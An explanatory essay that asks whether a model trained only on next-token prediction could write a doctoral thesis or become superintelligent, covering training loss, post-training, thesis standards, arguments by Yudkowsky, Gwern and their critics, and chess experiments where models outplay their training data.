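# Could a text predictor write a PhD thesis, and what would superintelligence need beyond prediction?

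## What a text predictor, a PhD thesis and superintelligence are

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text how to continue a piece of writing. The best-known family is GPT (short for "generative pre-trained transformer"), which the American company OpenAI has developed since 2018. The early GPT models learned one basic task, which was to estimate what comes next in a text. Some researchers think that enough training on this task could produce a system able to write a doctoral thesis, or even superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Others think it would fall well short of that, or would need additions to get there. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a fair amount of it arises because people use "GPT" for very different systems, and "PhD" for both a document and the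 training of the person who wrote it.

### Predicting the next token

Training starts with cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The" is normally one token, while a rarer word such as "superintelligence" may be split into two or three. The model has a fixed list of possible tokens. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the list has about 50,000. Every book and web page in the training collection becomes a long sequence of tokens from that list.

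The model takes in a stretch of the row and gives every token on the list a probability of coming next, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The training program then looks up which token really did come next and works out a penalty, the loss:

loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the true next token, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model is predicting the last word from the first five. If it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105. If it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.303, about 22 times as much. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards zero, so a model is penalised most for ruling out the true token.

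The model learns by adjusting its parameters, a huge set of numbers on which its behaviour depends. For each parameter, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this for each batch of text. The method can use text on such a scale because the text already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) puts its training at 300 billion tokens.

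The logarithm is there for a reason. The probability of a whole text is a product, in which each token's probability depends on the tokens before it:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the losses over a text add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the entire text. Lowering the total loss is therefore the same as making the real text more probable under the model.

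A model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. If a given opening is followed by "Paris" nine times in ten and by "Lyon" the tenth time, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.325. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 raise the average to 0.470, because each "Lyon" then adds a loss of 4.605, and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 raise it to 0.551. Training therefore rewards a model for accurately predicting what people write, even when what they write is false. But the formula doesn't restrict how the model arrives at its probabilities. To predict the last line of a proof, or the result that follows a description of an experiment, it may help to have something much richer than statistics about wording.

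A text predictor only outputs probabilities for the next token, so a program has to turn them into text through a loop called sampling. The program gives the model an opening, gets back the probabilities, draws one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the end of the opening and gives the model the extended text. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9, the program will draw it about nine times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens; at the lowest setting, the program always takes the most likely one. The loop runs until the program draws a special token that marks the end of a text or reaches a length limit. Each drawn token becomes part of the text the model uses for later predictions, so one odd draw early in a paragraph can affect everything after it.

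A thesis of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens in English, and each token takes one turn of this loop. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, so after about six more pages it could no longer use the first page of a chapter. This limit has largely gone. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's Nemotron models begin training on stretches of about 8,000 tokens and end up able to handle a million, enough for several long theses.

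### From GPT-3 to the systems of late 2026

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, such as the 2020 version of GPT-3. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without adjusting it for any of the tasks. They wrote each task into the opening text, sometimes with a few worked examples, and let the model continue. This worked much better as the models grew, and human evaluators had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from ones people had written, but the method still struggled on some tasks.

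A base model is still awkward to use because it continues whatever text it is given. Given the question "How should I structure my literature review?", it may produce an answer or five more questions, since questions on web pages often come in lists. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, describes the result of training on prediction as "knowledge without behavior".

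The systems people use in late 2026 have gone through several of those later stages. Midtraining continues text prediction on a narrower range of material, such as scientific writing or whole software projects, often in much longer stretches. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question, whereas a base model might continue the question's text. Preference tuning pushes the model towards responses that are scored higher by a person or by a smaller model that predicts what people like. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes outputs more likely when a program can confirm that they succeed. The standard example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is a program that checks mathematical answers. *What Broke & Why* notes that developers who want a model for reasoning that can be checked often skip preference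 tuning.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, which is added after training. The harness is ordinary computer code that assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools the model's output calls for, feeds back the results and repeats the cycle without human intervention. When somebody reports in 2026 that "GPT" did a piece of research, they nearly always mean a heavily post-trained model inside such a harness.

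Prediction still accounts for most of training when measured in tokens. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents one openly released model from start to finish, lists 7.1 trillion tokens of initial training, more than twenty times what GPT-3 was trained on, against about 100 billion for midtraining. But the amount of text a stage uses is a poor guide to how much it changes the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's early experiment with human feedback, in which people preferred the fine-tuned models to much larger base models at following instructions. That finding concerns usefulness and does not show that the smaller models knew more. One could read it as a sign that base models have many abilities they do not readily display.

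Prediction has also become harder to separate from other kinds of training. In the midtraining mixture of Singhal and colleagues, a tenth of the tokens comes from records of AI agents calling tools, testing changes to code and recovering from failures. Training on these records is still next-token prediction by the formula above, but the models that produced them had already had later training, and the records contain habits that are rare in human writing. After identical fine-tuning, a model midtrained on the full mixture scored 3.8 points higher than one with no midtraining on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Without the agent records, the gain was 0.8 points. A "base model" from 2026 may therefore have learned a good deal of agent behaviour from other models' output. GPT-3 is a clearer example of what prediction alone can do, although it is a much weaker model.

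### What a university asks of a thesis

Doctoral standards differ in detail between countries, but the British ones are explicit and fit the wider European framework. The Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education sets them out in *The Frameworks for Higher Education Qualifications of UK Degree Awarding Bodies* (2024). Candidates must show that they have created and interpreted new knowledge, through original research or other advanced scholarship, of a quality that satisfies peer review, extends the forefront of the discipline and merits publication. They must also show a systematic understanding of a substantial body of knowledge at that forefront, a detailed grasp of research techniques, and the ability to design and carry out a project, adjusting the design when unforeseen problems arise. This normally takes the equivalent of three full-time years.

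Only the requirement of new, publishable knowledge is something a reader could check from the document alone. The rest describes a person.

QAA's *Doctoral Degree Characteristics Statement* (2020) allows theses to vary a great deal. A thesis in a discursive subject may run to 100,000 words, while one in mathematics may be fairly short, built around a single elegant formula and an explanation of how the candidate reached it. Examiners look for original work that contributes to the subject and is of publishable quality, though they may accept a thesis in which only parts meet that standard. One piece of new knowledge that specialists accept is enough, even if it isn't a famous discovery.

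Then the candidate defends the thesis in an oral examination, the viva, usually before at least two examiners, one of them from outside the university. In Britain, examiners do not normally reveal the outcome beforehand because, according to QAA, one purpose of the viva is to check who wrote the thesis and whether the candidate took part in the research it describes. Only a minority of candidates fail outright, and examiners much more often ask for corrections.

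That check on authorship used to be a minor part of the proceedings. Daniel Lemire, a computer scientist at the University of Quebec, thinks AI has changed this entirely. In *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* (2026), he writes that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good mathematics thesis in a few weeks. The title of a post he published six days later, *A thesis isn’t enough for a PhD* (2026), distinguishes the thesis from the degree. By the end of November, in *Writing a paper is no longer a signal* (2026), he was arguing that neither a paper nor a thesis still signals high ability in its author. His evidence comes partly from his own work, in which AI agents now write complete papers with plots and tables. He also uses a chart of submissions to a journal he edits, which rise steeply after the spring to a peak of 112 manuscripts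 in a week. The chart shows that people are submitting far more papers, but not whether the papers are any good.

In an April 2026 essay on doctoral education, Rowe distinguishes four things people mean by "PhD": the degree, the document, the process of learning and the person who comes out at the end. In Rowe's account, universities certify the person and have used the document as evidence. This worked because nobody could write a competent literature review without reading widely, or sustain an argument over 80,000 words without some command of the field. Once a machine can supply the review and the argument, the document may be as good as ever but poor evidence about the person who submits it.

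Storey and Rowe disagree about what universities should do about this. Storey (2026), in *When AI writes the doctoral thesis*, wants them to make the viva a demanding examination again, with exploratory questions that a candidate cannot answer by reciting. Rowe doubts that universities can rely on the viva, arguing that examiners have mostly made up their minds from the thesis before it starts, and wants universities to assess a running record of drafts, abandoned ideas and conversations with AI. Rowe gives no figures on how often a viva changes the verdict, and practice varies between countries, so these doubts may apply to some systems more than others.

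In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) examined nearly all US doctoral dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to 2026. They found no AI-generated writing before 2023, but found some in 29% of the dissertations filed in 2026. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI. Graduates whose dissertations contained AI-generated writing were less likely to go into academic research than others from the same programme and year. Gross and colleagues suspect that AI is displacing some of the work through which scientists gain expertise. Another possible explanation is that students who already planned to leave for industry cared less about the prose. AI-generated writing in a dissertation also does not mean that AI did the research.

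To write a thesis, in the sense used here, a text predictor must produce a document with an original contribution that competent examiners would judge publishable. It need not become a researcher in Rowe's sense. How much of the contribution the text can contain depends heavily on the subject. In mathematics the text can be the entire contribution, because a correct new proof is complete on the page. A thesis in chemistry or anthropology reports on work done in a laboratory or a village, which a program that outputs only text can describe but not do. An account of an experiment that never took place would meet none of the standards above, however fluent and realistic it was.

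Lemire's *Research is not being disrupted* (2026) uses "research" far more loosely, for any attempt to try new things and ask new questions, including a gardener breeding a new tulip. The QAA's definition is a better standard for judging a machine because it sets a threshold, which Lemire's does not.

### How far beyond a thesis superintelligence lies

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition of superintelligence that people still use. He described a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined superintelligence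 as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

Bostrom's "virtually all" is slightly less strict than Good's "all", but both definitions exclude a machine that excels in only one area. Chess programs have beaten every human for decades, yet they meet neither definition. Neither definition specifies how the machine works, whether it learned from text, or whether it has goals of its own.

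The doctoral standard looks modest compared with these definitions. It requires one contribution in one specialism, of a sort that many thousands of people make every year. A system could write acceptable theses in every subject a university teaches and still never have an idea that a capable graduate student couldn't. Bostrom, however, also allows for superintelligence in a system that does everything a human mind can do but much faster, or in a great many lesser minds working together. Ten thousand copies of a good doctoral student, each finishing three years' work in an afternoon, might qualify as one of these kinds even if no copy were exceptional. But a system of the first kind must be able to do everything a human mind can do, and the ability to write theses does not meet that condition.

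### Three separate questions

What a pure predictor could do is therefore a separate question. Such a model would have GPT-3's kind of training, unlimited text and computing power, and a sampling loop. Experiments provide limited evidence about it, because the developers of leading models now train them beyond that stage. The arguments are mostly theoretical and concern what the loss rewards and what text contains.

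What present systems have done is only indirect evidence of what a pure text predictor could do. If a model with reinforcement learning and a harness of tools finds a new proof, that does not establish that prediction alone would have found it. When the same system botches the analysis of an experiment, the weakness could lie in the base model, the later training or the harness. The most informative comparisons test a base model and its own later-trained version on the same task.

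A machine that could write theses reliably might still lack things such as agency, better common sense and continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after a system has gone into use). The doctoral standard already includes some agency. The QAA expects a candidate to change a project's design when something unforeseen happens, and van Duijn and colleagues similarly define agents as things that act, observe the effects and adapt how they act. In a plain sampling loop, the model gets back only the token it has just helped to choose. A harness can also return the result of a test or a search. People who agree on every detail of the training still disagree about whether that turns a predictor into an agent.

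## The view that predicting text has no human ceiling

People wrote nearly all the text that GPT-3 learned from, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks a model trained to predict such text could become cleverer than the people who wrote it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and guessing the next word of everything on the internet. Anyone who did this really well would have to be more capable than the writers, because predicting what somebody will write is often harder than writing it.

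### Harder to predict than to write

His clearest example uses a hash function, which turns a piece of text (the plaintext) into a string of scrambled-looking characters (the hash). A computer can run a good hash function forwards in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards, short of trying one plaintext after another until the hash matches. Suppose a web page lists pairs, with each hash printed before its plaintext. Whoever made the list started from the plaintext and computed the hash, but a predictor reading from left to right sees the hash first and has to work out the plaintext.

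If the plaintext is eight random lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities. A predictor that cannot invert the hash can do no better than spread its probability evenly over all of them, for a loss of 26.1. A predictor that can invert it has a loss of zero. A predictor can therefore lower its loss by gaining an ability that the page's author never had or needed. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a list that gives the product of two primes and then the primes, since factoring the product is much harder than multiplying the primes. He adds that GPT obviously won't be able to factor the products of large primes.

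Ordinary writing has milder versions of this structure. The abstract of a scientific paper may give the finding before the paper explains how the researchers reached it, and a news story may open with an outcome that no one could have foreseen the day before. The writers already knew the outcome, but a predictor that hasn't seen the text before must infer it.

Mistakes can also be harder to predict than to make. A student needs no special talent to write that 7 × 8 is 54, but a predictor that expects "54" has to know something about how this student goes wrong. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to play that person's errors on stage without being prone to them herself. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who replied under the post, thinks this argument gives errors too much weight. He argues that the easiest way to predict a systematic error is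 often to go through the same faulty steps, and that a random error is about as predictable as a lottery number.

Some experimental evidence supports the basic claim. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained language models on sequences of 512 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of eight, in which the probability of each symbol depended only on the one before it. Each example began with a table of those probabilities with some entries missing. The program that generated the sequences had the full table, so it never had to estimate anything. The model learned to use the table where it could and to infer the missing entries from the sequence so far, and its final loss matched the theoretical value for doing both. It therefore learned a method that the program generating its data had never used, though not a superhuman one, since any statistics student could do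 the same.

### What the last fractions of the loss contain

A hash is a poor guide to what a model might learn, because it is designed to have no pattern to find. More realistic examples do have a pattern, even if the writer hasn't noticed it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post from July 2026, gives one that it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors keep case notes on a new disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later runs a fever, which the doctor writes down. To predict "fever" reliably from the preceding text, a model would need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors don't have. This seems plausible to me only if, as in good epidemiology, there are enough cases and the notes record the details that matter.

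*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument. A student asks a physics professor a question, the professor thinks silently and then answers, and a transcript ends up online. The transcript includes the answer but not the thinking. To predict the answer the first time it appears, a model would have to reproduce the result of that thinking, which takes knowledge of physics and the ability to apply it to a new question. A model that could do this would be able to reason about new physics at least as well as the professor. This follows almost by definition, so the argument depends on whether training ever produces a model that predicts this well.

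*The Scaling Hypothesis*, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in 2020 just after GPT-3 appeared, gave an early reason to think that predicting text might have no human ceiling. It holds that once researchers have a design that can be scaled up, they need only train larger networks on more varied data. On this view, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many different problems.

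Gwern describes how a model's loss, measured in bits per character, falls as it learns. (A model that gives the true character a 50% chance has a loss of one bit.) Random guessing has a loss of 8 bits. Learning that "e" is more common than "z" lowers this to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. After that, the gains become tiny. A weaker model guesses between "he" and "she" for a woman called Janelle, and learning to choose "she" lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character on average. Remembering whether someone in a story is alive or dead lowers it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

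Gwern estimated that people achieve about 0.7 bits, at least 0.4 better than the models of the time. Gwern wrote that this gap contained "everything": cause and effect, common sense, other people's motives, the thread of an argument. The essay's slogan for this idea was "the last bits are deepest". Gwern had long found the argument logically impeccable but unconvincing, because the necessary text or computing power might have been out of reach. GPT-3's steady improvement with size changed Gwern's mind.

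The comparison with people has since turned out to be less informative than it looked. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) notes that Shlegeris and colleagues had found by 2022 that language models were better than humans at predicting the next token of ordinary web text. Those models could not reason as well as people, but their broader factual knowledge and better estimates of which common word comes next outweighed, on average, the rare places where a person would have predicted better by reasoning. A model that predicted *every* passage as well as a thoughtful reader would be more capable than these models, but average loss cannot distinguish it from one that is only better on average.

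Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that a model can predict tokens well only if it grasps "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People's behaviour comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor would have to learn about those too. He thought it could then work out what a person far more able than anyone alive would do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

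### What shaped a system and what it does

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks the many people who reject this view because a language model is "just a next-token predictor" are confusing two levels of explanation. His February 2026 post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* starts with evolution, which shaped humans by favouring whatever helped them survive and reproduce. Someone doing a maths problem is still just doing maths, not thinking about sex or about how good grades lead to a good job and then to children.

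Alexander admits that this analogy is slightly off, because evolution corresponds better to the companies that design AI systems. Predictive coding is a closer match to next-token prediction. In this neuroscientific theory, the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself when it is wrong. A child would then learn to add partly because addition helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but nobody concludes from this that the child is only predicting the teacher.

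He also describes a study by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of how the model predicts where a line of text will break. This is literally next-token prediction, but Claude did it by representing the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and rotating the curve to compare positions, rather than simply looking up which tokens tend to come before a break.

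These arguments show that we can't infer what a system cannot do from how it learned. They give much less reason to expect any particular ability. Evolution selected for reproduction in both termites and physicists, so knowing what a process rewards doesn't tell us which abilities it will produce. Alexander's distinction also counts against Yudkowsky's title, because if prediction is only the task that shaped a model, then "GPTs are predictors" is an overstatement too. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* made that complaint, accepting that the training task is prediction but not that this settles what the trained model is. The same reviewer called the question of what a purely text-trained GPT could do "academic in 2024", since developers had by then added so much other training. That is a fair comment on products, but it doesn't settle what a purely text-trained GPT could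 do.

### What the task rewards and what training attains

A task can reward an ability that no program learns by training on it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, illustrated this in a comment on Yudkowsky's post with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program trained on it will win a third of the time, the same as by guessing, so you can't learn anything interesting about the program from how hard perfect play is.

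Kulveit's main objection is that brains also minimise prediction error, in their case about sensory input. With unlimited resources, that task is as hard as GPT's, because doing it perfectly would require understanding everything. The physicists who found the Higgs boson were, in a sense, predicting the output of a very complicated detector. So people have always had a task with no ceiling, and it hasn't made them superhuman. Kulveit thinks what matters is how a system uses its limited resources, and on what data.

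Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that he had meant something narrower. He meant that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task, so the human origin of the text does not limit what training rewards. Kulveit agrees with that conclusion but disputes the comparison of difficulty, which he thinks makes sense only once you specify how well each task has to be done. People can do the human task at a human level but would fail at GPT-4's task at GPT-4's level, and the reverse is true of GPT-4.

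A text predictor may never learn an ability that its training rewards, because the reward can be tiny. Suppose a difficult inference affects one token in a million, and making it raises the probability a model gives the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 2.2 millionths. Raising the probability of a token that appears once in every twenty from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the average loss by about 0.001, some 450 times as much. A model with limited capacity will therefore lower its loss far more by slightly improving its guesses about common words than by learning the difficult inference.

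A model can still learn from a faint signal, however. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would contain 300,000 instances of that inference, and the 7.1 trillion tokens of a more recent model would contain about seven million. That may be plenty if they all require the same skill. Easy tokens also contribute less to each update as the model learns to predict them, which is the mechanism Gwern was relying on. But much of the remaining error comes from tokens the model can never reliably predict, such as a surname or an arbitrary choice between two synonyms. How well a model learns a skill depends on how common the skill is, how many different texts require it, and whether partial progress towards it already improves prediction.

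Bachmann and Nagarajan found a case in which small steps did not help. They used a graph shaped like a star, with several arms running out from a centre. The model received a shuffled list of the connections, the centre, and a goal at the end of one arm, and had to write out the path from the centre to the goal. The easy solution is to start at the goal and trace the arm back. After training on 200,000 examples, the models still picked an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time. A version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text did no better.

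The cause was the way prediction training works. At each step the model sees the true path so far, so it can find the next node by looking up the current one in the list. It soon learns this shortcut for every node except the first, which requires finding the whole path in advance. That leaves only the first node to learn from. Getting most of the steps right doesn't help, because a single wrong step leads to a wrong node, so the model can't learn the answer gradually. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the model write the path backwards from the goal, it learned the task easily. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models trained with a different objective, which requires predictions further ahead and back along the sequence, also solved the task reliably.

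This is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, because that first node is a result that comes before the work behind it. Such text is the clearest case of prediction requiring more than writing did, and training failed on it here, even though a child could solve the problem. The models were small by today's standards, and Bachmann and Nagarajan only conjecture that something similar happens with real writing, such as a novel whose opening depends on a backstory revealed later. Still, the experiment shows that a model can fail at a prediction even when the solution is simple and examples are plentiful.

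Finzi and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the hash example. They took a row of 32 cells, each on or off, and applied a simple rule to it four times. The model saw the starting row with some cells missing and had to predict the final row. It reached the best possible loss, but the computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of missing cells, roughly as if it were trying every combination. Eight unknown letters have about as many combinations as 38 missing cells. Making the inference would still lower the loss at that point, but the computing power needed to learn it doubles with every missing cell.

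Even on ordinary text, prediction improves slowly as computing power grows. By the formula Gwern used, a thousandfold increase in computing power would lower GPT-3's loss by about 28%, which Gwern did not think would reach human level. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a second interview from November 2025, Sutskever said that the supply of training text is clearly finite and that he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He also said that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. These remarks don't contradict his 2023 account of what good prediction requires, but they are much less hopeful about how to achieve it.

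### Thinking in order to predict, or by way of predicting

Christiano also asked whether a model does its best thinking in order to work out what a person will write next, or by predicting how a person would reason. The loss alone cannot show which is true. He suggested comparing two requests, one for the outcome of a news story and one for a prediction of a person reasoning step by step about that outcome. If the second gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people have already written down, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people.

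Christiano expects the difference to disappear in the limit, where a model would be clever enough to have little use for human steps. But he also expects AI to transform the world well before that, so in practice the answer has to come from experiments. The answer matters for the thesis because a model of the first kind might predict an experiment's result by a route no scientist has thought of. The second kind would depend on methods already in its training text, though it could apply them faster and across more fields than any one scientist.

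Getting a text predictor to use its full ability is a further problem, because sampling from even a perfect predictor produces text with the same mix of insight and error as its training text. Given the opening of a mediocre student's thesis, it would continue with a mediocre thesis, like Yudkowsky's actress staying in character. A commenter called titotal argued that a chess model trained only on human games would come to understand Magnus Carlsen extremely well but would still play like a human, and that Stockfish, a program built to win, would easily beat it.

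Tom Shlomi answered that the order of the text offers a way round this. If the winner comes before the moves in the training games, one could write that White wins, and a good enough predictor would supply moves to match. Sutskever's suggestion to ask for an imaginary person of great insight relies on a similar trick. But while chess records include the winner, very little text is labelled as the work of someone wiser than any human, so the model would have to extrapolate from the human writing it was trained on.

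## The view that a text predictor stays at the level of its authors

Sceptics expect that a text predictor asked for superhuman work will write what humans imagine such work would look like. They can accept Yudkowsky's point that training rewards abilities the authors never had, and still doubt that those abilities would show up in the model's text. Some also doubt that human writing contains enough for a model to learn them.

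### Asking for a superintelligence's answer

In *Meta Programming GPT* (2020), dmtea, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, imagined giving GPT-3's successor an unfinished story that began "I asked the superintelligence how to cure cancer. The superintelligence responded". The model could continue with what people think a superintelligence would say, probably something vague about genetic engineering. Or it could work out what a real superintelligence would say, in which case it would have to be about as intelligent itself.

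dmtea admitted that the training text has examples only of the first kind, but called the objection that GPT is "trained to copy humans" fairly weak. GPT-3 could do sums it had never seen, so it seemed to have learned the process behind the text. In comments from the same period, dmtea put the chance that scaling up existing methods would lead to superintelligence at over 60%, up from under 30% before GPT-3.

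A commenter on the post explains why sums are a misleading comparison. A text predictor in effect estimates what would follow the opening if it appeared somewhere on the internet. After "24+51=" the best guess is 75, because people who write out sums mostly get them right. After the line about the superintelligence, the best guess is fiction, because no superintelligence has ever posted anything. The commenter thinks a real cure is unlikely to follow and expects any model at least as clever as a person to predict the same. Making the model cleverer therefore doesn't help, because the better it gets at working out who wrote a text, the more probability it will assign to a human having written this one. The commenter suggests starting instead with a realistic academic paper that reports a cure.

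A model might work out something that the people who wrote its training text didn't know, and still not write it down. Suppose doctors kept notes on a disease that none of them understood, and a model worked out from the notes that the disease comes from bats. If somebody then gives the model the first page of a paper by one of those doctors, the most accurate continuation is a confused paper, because that is what the doctor would have written. In the same way, a model could understand more physics than any physicist and never report it. On this argument, every character the model plays can be only about as intelligent as the cleverest person in the training text.

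One could still try to extract the theory by asking for predictions, such as whether a farmer who keeps bats but never touches them will fall ill. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical essay from around the start of 2022, quotes the physicist David Deutsch on the limits of this approach. Deutsch imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but explains nothing. It could predict that a spaceship will explode on take-off, but engineers would have to work out for themselves how to fix it. The essay grants that one could ask a godlike oracle to predict how a human would write the instruction manual. But if no human could write a good manual, the oracle would accurately predict a bad manual.

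This argument concerns what the model writes, not what it is able to do. If the knowledge is in the model, a modest amount of further training might bring it out, as some people who make the argument expect. The argument is a good reason not to expect superhuman text from a pure predictor, but a poor reason to think that systems built on a predictor have the same limit.

### Interpolation and missing knowledge

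*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* also questions the ability itself. It hypothesizes that models like GPT work mainly by interpolation, which means filling in the gaps between the examples they were trained on. The essay gives the example of a network trained on many points from the curve y = x², with x between 0 and 10, that learns to join them with short straight lines. The network will be accurate within that range. But at x = 20, where the true value is 400, extending the last line gives about 300. More points between 0 and 10 won't fix this, because the network hasn't learned the rule.

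Galileo, by contrast, found that a pendulum's period depends on its length but not its weight, a rule that also holds for pendulums nobody has built. The essay's author finds it hard to believe that a GPT model would come up with such a rule from reading about pendulums, but concedes that people took a long time to find it too.

The author recognises one exception, known as grokking, in which a small model trained on something like modular arithmetic suddenly starts getting every unseen case right because it has found the exact rule. The author expects this to be rare, because endlessly many functions fit any set of data and training may not find the true one. In one experiment, a small network failed to learn the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid game, from more than a million examples, although it could represent those rules exactly.

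One of the replies calls "neural nets just interpolate" a bad criticism. Taken literally, it is false, since no model sees nearly enough examples to fill the space of possible inputs. And if a model interpolates between features it has learned, it isn't clear that this limits it much. For example, the parabola becomes a straight line when plotted against x² instead of x, and extending that line gives exactly 400 at x = 20. So a model's limits depend on which features it learns, and we can't tell that just from knowing that it interpolates.

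*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) tries to make the limit precise by defining a model's reach through the dates of its training data and the data's "support", meaning all the input-output pairs that have a probability above zero in the data. But models leave this support all the time. In a sample of a million chess games, most positions between about move 16 and the endgame occur only once, so nearly every new game soon reaches a position the model has never seen, and chess models keep playing from such positions.

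*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests this more deliberately. Researchers trained a model to copy the moves of Stockfish, a chess program, on about 528 million positions. They left out every position of certain kinds, then tested the model on those kinds. They found that it could combine what it had learned in new ways. Chess has a small set of fixed rules, though, so this was a much easier case than a new area of science.

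David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, worry instead about the limits of the training text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect superhuman abilities to come from agents that learn mainly from their own experience. They write that what models can learn from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" in fields such as mathematics, programming and science (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). Human text doesn't go beyond human knowledge, so a model that learns only from text has no examples of what people have yet to discover.

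This matters more in some subjects than in others. In the comments on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, Yudkowsky's supporters and critics discussed whether a model trained on scientific papers up to 2010 could write the papers of 2020. One commenter gave the example of a newly discovered species of bacteria, which no earlier paper describes and whose properties nobody could derive from first principles. Another replied that Darwin saw an orchid of an unusual shape and correctly concluded that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist. So some discoveries already follow from what people have written, while others require new observations. Mathematics is the extreme case of the first kind, because a theorem follows from axioms already in print.

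A model that goes beyond its text also has to avoid making things up. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for judging how much a sample has missed. If 200 of the 1,000 facts in a sample occur only once, the chance that the next fact is new is about 20%. Discoveries and falsehoods both come from this missing part. The paper places discoveries on a narrow frontier of plausible guesses and finds that even there they are mixed with hallucinations. A predictor that makes bold guesses would therefore need a proof or an experiment to show which are true.

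### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Researchers can test whether a predictor can outperform its authors, and chess is convenient because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models, called ChessFormers, on human games from the website Lichess, by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers gave them no board, rules or player ratings. To rate the models, they had each one play 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of strength, counting a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

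At a temperature of 0.001, a model almost always plays the move it assigns the highest probability. At this setting, the models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, so the first played about 500 points better than any player it had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

Temperature matters because a model that samples in the ordinary way, at a temperature of 1, also copies the blunders of the players it learned from. Its moves are a mixture of theirs, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such a mixture can't score better on average than the best of those players. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, while the rest divide evenly between three bad ones. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. Halving the temperature squares each probability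 before rescaling them to total 1, which raises this to 57%. At 0.001, the model almost always plays the best move, although most of the players missed it.

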